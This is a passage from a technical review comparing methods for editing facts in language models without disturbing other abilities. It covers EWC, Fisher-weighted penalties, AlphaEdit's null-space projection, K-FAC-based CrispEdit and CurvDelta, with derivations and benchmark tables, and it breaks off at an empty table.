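Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. When the penalty on each weight was scaled by its Fisher information, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first. On a sequence of ten Atari games, an agent trained without EWC never scored better overall than an agent that could play one game. With EWC it learned several, though it did worse than ten separately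 trained agents.

To find out why, they added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values do carry information about importance. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did just as much damage as noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

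### The Bayesian reading

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty with Bayes' rule. The probability of the weights given both data sets is

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The first term is the loss on B with its sign reversed. The second contains everything learned from A, and they approximate it with a bell curve centred on wᴬ:

log p(w | A) ≈ −½ N Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)² + constant

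where N is the number of examples in A. Finding the most probable weights then amounts to minimizing the EWC loss, with λ in place of N. A weight with a high Fisher value gets a stiff spring because A's data leave little doubt about its value.

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, explains that this approximation requires training on A to have reached a minimum and the network to predict A's answers almost perfectly, so that Fisher information can approximate the Hessian. Huszár also notes that such approximations tend to understate uncertainty when data are limited, which is consistent with the result of the noise test.

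Huszár's main objection is to how Kirkpatrick and colleagues handle a third task. They describe adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Suppose a network has one weight, the loss on task A is ½w² and the loss on task B is ½(w − 1)². Training on A gives w = 0, and then training on B with the penalty for A gives w = 0.5. The sum of the two losses is a parabola centred on 0.5, so the combined penalty for the third task should be centred there too. But penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 add up to one centred on 0.25, which is too close to A's optimum because A's loss already influenced the value 0.5. The remedy is to keep a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together.

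### Other weaknesses of EWC

EWC ignores interactions between weights, and Garg and colleagues point out that it also depends heavily on how λ is tuned. Tuning is difficult partly because the original paper gives few details about how to compute the Fisher values, and in van de Ven's tests the best λ could differ by orders of magnitude between methods of computing them.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame EWC's poor results on the empirical Fisher, which nearly vanishes when a network is confident and correct. They reverse the sign of every logit before computing the gradients, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient instead of a tiny one. They report that this clearly outperforms EWC on image classification and on instruction tuning with images.

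However, the importances computed from reversed logits are a doubtful guide to sensitivity. In the three-city example, the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.98, Tacoma 0.015 and Paris 0.005, and the reversed logits give the three weights importances of 0.99, 0.06 and 0.56. The Paris weight therefore gets nine times as much protection as the Tacoma weight, although the true Fisher information shows that the output is only a third as sensitive to the Paris weight.

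EWC also works best when the network knows which task it is doing. Li and colleagues tested it only in that setting, citing earlier evidence that it performs poorly in others. Van de Ven's networks had a separate output layer for each task. A language model uses one output layer for all tasks and gets no task label, so good results from these experiments may not carry over to editing.

### AlphaEdit's projection

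AlphaEdit protects patterns of input to a matrix instead of single weights. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the keys of facts that the edit should preserve, which form the columns of a matrix K₀. If a change D satisfies DK₀ = 0, then

(W + D)K₀ = WK₀

and the down-projection's output for those keys stays exactly the same, however large D is. Such a D lies in the null space of K₀. To find one, the method proceeds as follows:

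1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the collected keys use that direction.
3. Discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01, put the rest in the columns of a matrix U₀, and compute the projector P = U₀U₀ᵀ.
4. Use DP in place of D, so that the change has no effect along the discarded directions.

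Let K₁ hold the keys of the new edits, K_p the keys of earlier edits, and E = V₁ − WK₁ the difference between the desired and current outputs. AlphaEdit chooses D to minimize

‖DPK₁ − E‖² + ‖DPK_p‖² + λ‖DP‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term makes the new edits work, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. The default λ is 1.

Projection can account for interactions between weights that a diagonal penalty ignores. Suppose a row of W has two weights, and an edit should raise its output for the key (1, 0) by 1 while preserving its output for the key (1, 1). Projection changes the weights by (1, −1), which achieves both. A diagonal Fisher penalty treats the weights as equally important but independent, so it changes only the first, and the preserved output also rises by 1.

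The guarantee is weaker in practice because the null space of the keys probably contains only the zero vector. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, and 100,000 varied keys will normally cover every direction at least slightly. Which directions count as free therefore depends on the cutoff of 0.01.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9 percent and a specificity of 67.9 percent, compared with 65.7 and 51.6 percent for MEMIT. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores for AlphaEdit, but found that the protection doesn't last. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 49 percent on all four models they tested, about the same as choosing at random between the old answer and the new one.

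They suggest that the null space fills up as edits accumulate. This doesn't explain why efficacy on GPT-J was back at 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits, when the space should have been even fuller. They leave open whether that recovery is real. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, after only 2,000 edits. In Gemma-2, a normalization step after the feed-forward block rescales its output, so a change to W doesn't have the effect that AlphaEdit calculates.

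### What the projector contributes

In *FisherEdit*, Yang and colleagues examined which part of AlphaEdit protects the model's other abilities. On Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cutoff, so the projector P was almost the identity matrix, which would leave D unchanged. When they removed P and kept everything else, efficacy, generalization and specificity hardly changed over most of the range of λ.

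Changing λ had a much larger effect. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the model's scores collapsed. At 10⁻⁴ the updates occasionally spiked, and from 10⁻³ upward they stayed bounded. Raising λ from 10⁻³ to 1 changed the average of the three scores by only 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B.

They also tried lowering the cutoff so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply because the edited facts' keys lie partly along the removed directions.

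A projector that looks like the identity can still matter. If most of a typical key's length lies along a few dozen heavily used directions, removing only those directions protects a great deal. The test without the projector is therefore better evidence of whether it matters than its resemblance to the identity, and some of the results below suggest that it contributes something.

### From projection to a Fisher penalty

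Yang and colleagues drop the projector and weight the size penalty by Fisher information:

‖DK₁ − E‖² + ‖DK_p‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼDᵢⱼ²

Here Fᵢⱼ is the diagonal Fisher value of the weight in row i and column j of W. This is EWC's penalty, but the rest of the objective is also quadratic, so the change can be computed directly instead of by training.

Each term is a sum over the rows of D, so each row has its own separate problem. Let δ be one row of D, e the matching row of E, and f the matching row of Fisher values. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

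(δK₁ − e)K₁ᵀ + δK_pK_pᵀ + λδ diag(f) = 0

where diag(f) is the matrix with f on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Collecting the terms in δ gives the solution

δ = eK₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λ diag(f))⁻¹

Written this way, three editors differ only in the last term inside the brackets.

| Editor | Last term | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | K₀K₀ᵀ | Outputs for a sample of preserved keys |
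| AlphaEdit without its projector | λ times the identity | All weights equally |
| FisherEdit | λ diag(f) | Weights with high Fisher values |

For a single edit with key k and no earlier edits, the solution becomes

δⱼ = e · (kⱼ/fⱼ) / (λ + Σₗ kₗ²/fₗ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the harm-minimizing formula for choosing weights, with the key in place of the gradient. Suppose the key is (2, 1), the output should rise by 1, and the Fisher values are 0.8 and 0.05. The table compares the solutions for a very small λ.

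| Rule | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.065 |
| Fisher penalty | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.020 |
| Mask that frees only weight 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |

The Fisher penalty does slightly better than the mask because a small change to the sensitive weight replaces a larger change to the other one. The formula divides by the Fisher values, so it puts most of the edit into weights that score close to zero. EWC underestimated the importance of such weights in the noise test, and a weight that hardly matters on the reference set may matter on other text.

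### What the Woodbury identity saves

The matrix in brackets is m × m, where m is the length of a key. It is the same for every row of D if the penalty is uniform, so one inversion is enough. Fisher values make it differ from row to row, so Llama-3-8B's down-projection would need 4,096 inversions, one for each row.

The Woodbury identity makes these inversions much cheaper. Put the new and old keys side by side in a matrix U with r columns, one for each edit so far, and write Λ for λ diag(f). Then

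(UUᵀ + Λ)⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹ − Λ⁻¹U (I + UᵀΛ⁻¹U)⁻¹ UᵀΛ⁻¹

Inverting Λ only requires dividing by its diagonal entries, and the remaining matrix to invert is r by r instead of m by m. This reduces the work for each row from roughly m³ operations to mr² + r³. With m = 14,336, the first batch of 100 edits takes about 140 million operations per row instead of about 3 trillion. The tenth batch takes about 15 billion because the method keeps every earlier key. After 5,000 edits, the identity would reduce the work only by a factor of six, and Yang and colleagues name this growth as an obstacle to longer sequences.

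### Why small steps don't escape the penalty

The penalty applies to each batch's change from the current weights, not to the total change from the original ones. It might seem that many small steps could carry an important weight a long way at little cost. Huszár's argument about the third task shows why this doesn't happen. Let D₁ be the solution for the first batch, which minimizes

J(D) = ‖DK₁ − E₁‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼDᵢⱼ²

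Because D₁ is the minimum, a further change D₂ adds no first-order term:

J(D₁ + D₂) = J(D₁) + ‖D₂K₁‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(D₂)ᵢⱼ²

The last two terms are the ones FisherEdit adds to the objective for the second batch, when K₁ has become the set of old keys. Editing in two or more batches therefore gives the same result as making all the edits at once with a single penalty centred on the original weights. This holds exactly only if the keys and desired outputs stay fixed. In a real model they shift somewhat, because editing one layer changes the keys that reach the next.

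### Results after 1,000 edits

Yang and colleagues edited the down-projections of layers 4 to 8 in three models, with λ = 10⁻³ throughout. They estimated the Fisher values once, from 1,000 MMLU questions. In the main test, they added about 1,000 false facts (975 after removing incomplete records) in batches of 100, without resetting the model between batches. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. In the masked versions, they replaced some of the Fisher values with the layer's median.

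| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, λ = 1 (default) | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 | 87.73 |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 10⁻³ | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 | 88.54 |
| Uniform penalty | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 | 87.71 |
| FisherEdit | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 | 88.83 |
| FisherEdit, top 1% masked | 99.49 | 90.87 | 74.03 | 88.13 |
| FisherEdit, only top 10% kept | 99.69 | 91.49 | 74.29 | 88.49 |

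Fisher weighting raises specificity by 3.46 points over the uniform penalty and leaves the other two scores almost unchanged. Masking the top 1 percent of Fisher values removes 1.65 points, or about 48 percent of the gain, while keeping only the top 10 percent preserves about 60 percent of the gain. The highest values therefore account for much of the benefit, which makes sense because they are much larger than typical values. In layer 4, the top 1 percent of weights hold 17 percent of the total Fisher information in Llama-3-8B and 53 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Fisher values with random numbers, all three scores fell, with generalization down to 85.7, so uneven penalties don't help by themselves.

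The table also gives some reason to doubt their account of AlphaEdit. If its projector did nothing, AlphaEdit with λ = 10⁻³ would be identical to the uniform penalty, which uses the same λ, but AlphaEdit's specificity is 2.73 points higher. Either the few dozen directions the projector removes are worth protecting, or the two runs differed in some other way. If the projector is responsible, it achieves most of the improvement that the Fisher values do on this model.

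The Fisher estimate needs surprisingly little data.

| MMLU questions | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.84 | 74.18 | 87.94 |
| 100 | 92.15 | 73.48 | 88.44 |
| 500 | 91.12 | 75.10 | 88.67 |
| 1,000 | 91.28 | 75.13 | 88.66 |
| 2,000 | 90.76 | 74.66 | 88.40 |

With only 50 questions, specificity was about 2 points higher than with the uniform penalty. One likely reason is that a weight's gradient at each token is the product of its neuron's activation and the sensitivity of the output it feeds. A few examples may be enough to show which neurons are active and which outputs are sensitive, even though one matrix has 59 million weights. The scores don't rise steadily with more data. The run with 1,000 questions used the same settings as the main result, yet their specificity differs by 0.55 points, so differences of about half a point in these tables mean little.

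The largest gains came on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same. Specificity rose from 33.4 percent with AlphaEdit to 42.3 percent with FisherEdit on Olmo-3-7B, and from 45.7 to 51.1 percent on Mistral-7B. In one example, the edit changed the explorer Sharifah Mazlina's occupation to music professor. The model's answer for her citizenship was still Malaysian after editing with FisherEdit, but Iran after editing with AlphaEdit.

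### How large the gain is

FisherEdit's default λ is a thousand times smaller than AlphaEdit's, so Yang and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit with λ set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table gives average scores on the main test.

| Model | AlphaEdit, default | AlphaEdit, best λ | FisherEdit | Lead over best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.73 | 88.54 | 88.83 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.84 | 77.32 | 79.21 | 1.89 |
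| Olmo-3-7B | 82.69 | 83.10 | 84.08 | 0.98 |

FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B is too small to mean much. Its leads on Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B are more convincing, especially since FisherEdit used the same λ for every model while AlphaEdit used the best of four values for each. Nearly all of the advantage on those two models is in generalization, which is odd for a method designed to protect other facts. The Fisher penalty may allow larger changes to weights that hardly affect the reference set, so the model learns the new fact more thoroughly.

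Shuffling the edits points the same way. Yang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-8B test with three random orders:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.69 | 90.17 | 73.75 | 87.87 |
| FisherEdit | 99.79 | 92.68 | 73.91 | 88.80 |

FisherEdit had the higher average in all three orders, by 0.76 to 1.03 points. The gap in generalization has a p-value of 0.013, but that measure was chosen for testing because it showed the largest gap. The two methods are practically equal in specificity.

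FisherEdit's specificity was 75.68 in the benchmark's own order, well above its average of 73.91 in the shuffled orders, where the standard deviation was only 0.16. The comparisons with the uniform penalty and the masked versions all used the benchmark's order. They are good evidence that Fisher values matter in that order, but we don't know whether the 3.46-point gain would be the same in another. Yang and colleagues also didn't test AlphaEdit with its best λ in the shuffled orders.

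### Whether the Fisher values go out of date

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that methods in the EWC family usually compute importance once and then hold it fixed. FisherEdit does the same, although every batch changes the weights on which the estimate depends. The importance values change little, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 between those before and after 1,000 edits.

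Yang and colleagues also tried updating the values after each batch:

F_new = γF_old + (1 − γ)F_batch

The average score fell from 88.83 to 88.31 with γ = 0.99 and to 88.41 with γ = 0.9. They take this as support for fixed values, since there was little drift to correct. But the update may have failed because they computed F_batch on the facts they had just edited, with the new answers as labels, and not on MMLU questions. F_batch therefore measures which weights the new facts depend on, and the objective already protects those facts through their keys.

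The update may also weaken the protection of everything else. After a successful edit, the model gives the new answer a high probability, so the squared gradients on that answer are close to zero, and averaging them into the Fisher values shrinks the penalty. With γ = 0.9, the original values have 39 percent of their initial weight by the tenth batch. Estimating the values again on MMLU after each batch would be a fairer test of whether they go out of date. This question matters more for longer sequences of edits. The published FisherEdit results stop at 1,000 edits, while Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit had broken down by 5,000.

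## Protecting directions instead of single weights

FisherEdit and elastic weight consolidation use diagonal penalties, which leave out interactions between weights. When two weights change together, the full quadratic penalty can range from zero to twice the diagonal estimate, depending on whether the changes cancel or reinforce each other.

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and an edit should preserve its output for the input (1, 1), where p = 0.5. Each entry of the Fisher matrix for this input is p(1 − p)xᵢxⱼ, so all four entries are 0.25.

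| Change to the weights | Shift in the logit | Full estimate, ½uᵀFu | Diagonal estimate | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | +2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The diagonal estimate is the same for both changes, although the first has no effect and the second raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88.

With the full matrix F, an editor can protect directions, which are fixed combinations of changes to several weights. The natural directions to use are the eigenvectors of F, in this case (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction, and the penalty for moving along that direction is half the curvature times the squared distance. The curvature is 0.5 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so the editor can move along (1, −1) without penalty even though the output depends on both weights.

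The full Fisher matrix for one down-projection in Llama-3-8B would have 59 million rows and columns. An editor who wants to protect directions therefore needs a much smaller approximation that keeps some of the interactions between weights.

### K-FAC for one layer

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, uses the form of a layer's gradient. Let a be the input vector to a weight matrix W, s = Wa its output, and g the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to s. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount changes sᵢ by aⱼ times that amount, so the derivative for that weight is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product gaᵀ.

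The Fisher entry for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

E[gᵢgₖ · aⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ]

Writing A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ggᵀ], the layer's Fisher matrix becomes

F ≈ A ⊗ S

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, a large matrix that contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. The two small matrices are enough to compute the cost of a change D:

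½ E[(gᵀDa)²] ≈ ½ tr(S D A Dᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries.

This formula also shows how K-FAC relates to earlier editors. If S is the identity matrix, the formula gives half the average squared change in the layer's output, which is MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys up to a constant. AlphaEdit's projector also uses only the information in A. Including S accounts for how strongly the model's predictions depend on each of the layer's outputs.

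K-FAC rests on two assumptions, which *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks using Kronecker Product* (2022) states. The first is that derivatives in different layers are uncorrelated, so K-FAC sets every entry that links two layers to zero. If an editor changes five layers at once, K-FAC can't detect whether the changes reinforce each other. The second is that a layer's input activations are independent of its output gradients. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that K-FAC therefore loses the connection between the two on the same example. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that the Kronecker form is exact for deep linear networks, but language models aren't linear.

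Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. In 60 percent of the reference texts, the input is (1, 0) and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. In the rest, the input is (0, 1) and the probability is 0.99.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.150 | 0.004 |
| K-FAC | 0.092 | 0.062 |
| K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues | 0.150 | 0.004 |

The output is about 38 times as sensitive to weight 1 as to weight 2, but K-FAC estimates the ratio as only 1.5. This is because it averages the output gradients over all the texts before combining them with the activations. The plain diagonal gets this case right, so K-FAC isn't always better.

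The last row uses EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC from *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018). It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. For fixed eigenvectors, this choice minimizes the squared error in the matrix (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024), but the eigenvectors themselves can still be wrong.

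### How CrispEdit works

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses K-FAC to determine which directions an edit may take. It starts from the constrained problem of minimizing the loss on the edits while keeping the model's behaviour on a reference set within a distance ε of the original.

The obvious distance is the change in the reference loss. But near the original weights, that loss has a first-order term unless training reached a minimum, which is rarely the case for a large language model. Ikram and colleagues therefore use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order part. If z₀ and z are the logits before and after the edit, it is

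ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀) · (z − z₀)

The second-order expansion of the Bregman divergence in the weights is exactly the Gauss–Newton form, even if the model was not trained to convergence. With a softmax, the terms that involve the right answer cancel, which leaves the KL divergence from the old output to the new one. The constraint is then ½uᵀFu ≤ ε, where u is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix, so CrispEdit and FisherEdit approximate the same quantity in different ways.

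The editing procedure has three steps:

1. Run sample text from Wikipedia through the original model, estimate A and S for each matrix to be edited, and find their eigenvectors.
2. Pair every eigenvector of S with every eigenvector of A. Each pair defines one direction for the whole matrix, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. Forbid the steepest directions, which together hold a share γ of the total curvature.
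3. Fine-tune on the edits, removing the forbidden directions from the gradient before every update.

For a gradient matrix Q, the third step computes

Q′ = U_out [(U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M] U_inᵀ

The columns of U_out and U_in are the eigenvectors of S and A, respectively. The innermost product rotates the gradient so that each entry belongs to one direction. M contains a 1 for every allowed direction and a 0 for every forbidden one, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the outer matrices rotate the result back. In the two-weight example, a gradient of (3, 1) has a component of 2.83 along (1, 1) and 1.41 along (1, −1). Removing the first component and rotating back leaves (1, −1), which doesn't affect the output for the retained input.

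The tolerance ε doesn't appear in these steps. The user chooses γ instead, and the procedure never checks how far the outputs have moved.

A sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, handles edits that arrive in batches. After each batch of 100, it estimates A and S on the new edits and adds them to running averages. Updates for later batches then avoid directions that matter for earlier edits, and the editor doesn't have to keep the text of those edits.

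These estimates use every token of the prompt and answer. When Ikram and colleagues used only the answer tokens, with batches of 500, reliability fell from 71.1 to 12 percent. They aren't sure why, but suspect the cause is that K-FAC treats tokens as independent. Another possible reason is that gradients on successfully edited answers are close to zero, so S hardly reflects the edits.

### A test against the exact Hessian

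Ikram and colleagues first tried the idea on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it to 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while blocking high-curvature directions. They repeated this for many values of γ and compared the accuracy on clothing with the remaining accuracy on digits.

The Gauss–Newton matrix gave almost as good a trade-off as the exact Hessian, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss–Newton result. A projection based only on input activations did worse, so the output gradients contain useful information. In this test, CrispEdit recomputed the forbidden directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25 percent, but for language models it computes them once, before any edits.

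### Three thousand edits

The main experiment edited 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering data set, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly in free text, as graded by another language model. The context is a short instruction to answer the question. GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Method | Reliability with context | Reliability without context | MMLU | GSM8K |
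|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning without projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning one tuned layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |

The GSM8K scores come from 200 problems, so each has a standard error of about 3 points. CrispEdit's 76.0 is therefore no real improvement on the original model's 73.5, but AlphaEdit's drop to 45.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

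The clearest evidence for the projection comes from comparing CrispEdit with fine-tuning without projection. The projection preserved maths ability and raised reliability from 46.8 to 80.5 percent, even though restricting an edit should make it harder. The model fine-tuned without projection scored lower partly because it sometimes repeated fragments of the new answer endlessly, which the grader marked as wrong.

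The comparison with AlphaEdit is less direct because CrispEdit trains the down-projections of layers 19 to 23 by gradient descent, while AlphaEdit calculates its changes in one step and usually makes them in layers 4 to 8. On two other data sets, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, the results were mixed. With context, CrispEdit was 4 to 5 points more reliable than AlphaEdit, but without context, AlphaEdit led by 50.5 to 38.4 percent on CounterFact and by 73.9 to 28.4 percent on WikiBigEdit. AlphaEdit still damaged GSM8K scores on both data sets.

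Fine-tuning a single layer, the method from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, is the most serious alternative to CrispEdit because it needs no curvature estimates. It preserved general abilities as well as CrispEdit did, but fewer edits succeeded. The gap grew with 10,000 edits, when reliability with context was 53.5 percent for the single layer and 77.4 percent for CrispEdit. AlphaEdit fell to 0.3 percent. Ikram and colleagues think one layer doesn't have enough capacity for so many facts. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, however, the single layer beat CrispEdit on WikiBigEdit by 76.8 to 62.9 percent.

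### The threshold and the reference set

Ikram and colleagues varied γ while keeping the reference set at 10,000 samples. Reliability here is with context.

| γ | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE GSM8K | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.7 | 80.5 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.8 | 73.0 | 51.6 | 76.5 |

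They describe the preservation of base abilities as reasonably robust, even at γ = 0.5. That holds for ZsRE, but on CounterFact the same value lowered the GSM8K score by 30 points. A γ of 0.99 protected the model but restricted the edits too much.

The main results used a γ of 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two data sets. With 0.9 for ZsRE as well, CrispEdit's reliability with context would have been 71.2 percent, about the same as AlphaEdit and the single tuned layer. Its lead on that measure therefore depends on choosing γ separately for each data set, although its advantage over AlphaEdit in general abilities does not.

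The next table varies the size of the reference set on ZsRE, with γ fixed at 0.9.

| Reference samples | Reliability with context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no projection) | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

A hundred samples are enough to protect the model's maths ability. With more than 500, reliability falls somewhat. This may be because a larger sample uses a wider range of directions, so covering 90 percent of the total curvature takes more of them and leaves fewer for the edits.

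A projection built from those reference samples won't protect an ability that uses directions orthogonal to theirs. In *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated K-FAC's steepest directions from a small number of examples per task. They found that the directions overlapped for related tasks and were close to orthogonal for unrelated ones. They also use the steepest directions in the opposite way, training new tasks only along them because these affect the new task most.

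### Updates that leave the allowed directions

Even if CrispEdit chooses the right directions, its updates don't stay within them. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to CrispEdit's use of Adam. CrispEdit projects the gradient onto the chosen directions first, and Adam then divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

If the retained input is (1, 2), moving the weights along (2, −1) leaves its logit unchanged. But when the projected gradient is (2, −1), Adam's first step rescales both entries to the same size, so the weights move along (1, −1) instead. A step of (1, −1) changes the retained logit by 1.

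CurvDelta avoids this by training an unrestricted matrix and adding a projected copy of it to the original weights, so the change to the weights stays in the allowed space whatever the training algorithm does. In an unlearning test with the same projectors, projecting the change worked better than projecting the gradients.

CurvDelta's rule for choosing directions is also stricter than CrispEdit's. CurvDelta removes the leading eigenvectors of A and S separately, while CrispEdit ranks each combined direction by the product of its two eigenvalues. If each matrix has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the four combined directions have curvatures of 100, 1, 1 and 0.01. CrispEdit can forbid the direction with curvature 100 and allow the other three, but if CurvDelta removes the leading eigenvector of each matrix, it allows only the direction with curvature 0.01.

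Xiao and colleagues compared the two methods by training Llama-2-7B on 100,000 examples to solve maths problems, which is a much larger change than editing facts. The table shows average scores on two maths tests and three tests of general knowledge.

| Method | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 |
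| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuning with reference text mixed in | 36.6 | 42.5 |

Mixing in reference text, which requires no curvature estimates, did best here but worst on Gemma-3-1B, so the ranking evidently depends on the model. On Gemma-3-1B, it reduced the general knowledge score from 24.2 to 14.4, while CrispEdit kept it at 23.4 and CurvDelta at 22.9.

They also tested whether curvature is a good way to choose directions or whether any restriction of the same size would do. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget some fictional authors using low-curvature, high-curvature or random directions. At the largest learning rate, the model forgot less with the high-curvature and random directions than with the low-curvature ones, and it also lost general ability. This is better evidence for using curvature than a comparison with unrestricted fine-tuning, because all three sets of directions had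 the same number of dimensions.

### The dispute over null-space projection

Ikram and colleagues and Yang and colleagues criticize AlphaEdit for seemingly opposite reasons. Ikram and colleagues conclude that it is too restrictive, because they prove that its allowed space is never larger than the one defined by the Gauss–Newton matrix. If DK₀ = 0, the edited layer gives the same outputs for all the reference keys, so the model's predictions on them can't change. The reverse isn't true, because a change can alter the layer's output in ways that later layers don't carry through to the predictions. Yang and colleagues found that the projector AlphaEdit uses in practice removes only a few dozen directions out of 14,336.

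Distinguishing the exact null space from the approximate one resolves most of this conflict. The proof concerns changes for which DK₀ is exactly zero, and *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that typically only a change of zero qualifies, so the exact rule is too strict to use. AlphaEdit instead applies a cutoff, which is very loose by default, and with a cutoff the proof no longer shows which method allows more changes.

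Both groups' experiments fit this explanation. Ikram and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEdit has to use a loose approximation to make its edits work, which harms general abilities. Yang and colleagues tightened the cutoff and found that general abilities were better preserved but edits worked less well. Researchers still disagree about whether any cutoff on the input directions alone gives good results. The LeNet-5 test suggests that output gradients help, but it compared training methods on an image classifier and did not test AlphaEdit on a language model.

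AlphaEdit and CrispEdit also set their cutoffs differently. AlphaEdit compares each eigenvalue with a fixed number, so doubling every key vector would quadruple the eigenvalues and could change which directions count as free. CrispEdit's γ is a share of the total, so this scaling doesn't affect it.

A loose cutoff lets each edit disturb the reference keys slightly. Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and found that it grew steadily with AlphaEdit, often exceeding the disturbance from MEMIT, which has no projector. Their method, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but brings back MEMIT's penalty on changes to the reference outputs. It also recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits to cover the facts already edited. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projector, because with a fixed one the keys of earlier edits build up in the supposedly free space.

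The table shows efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. Every method took earlier edits into account.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
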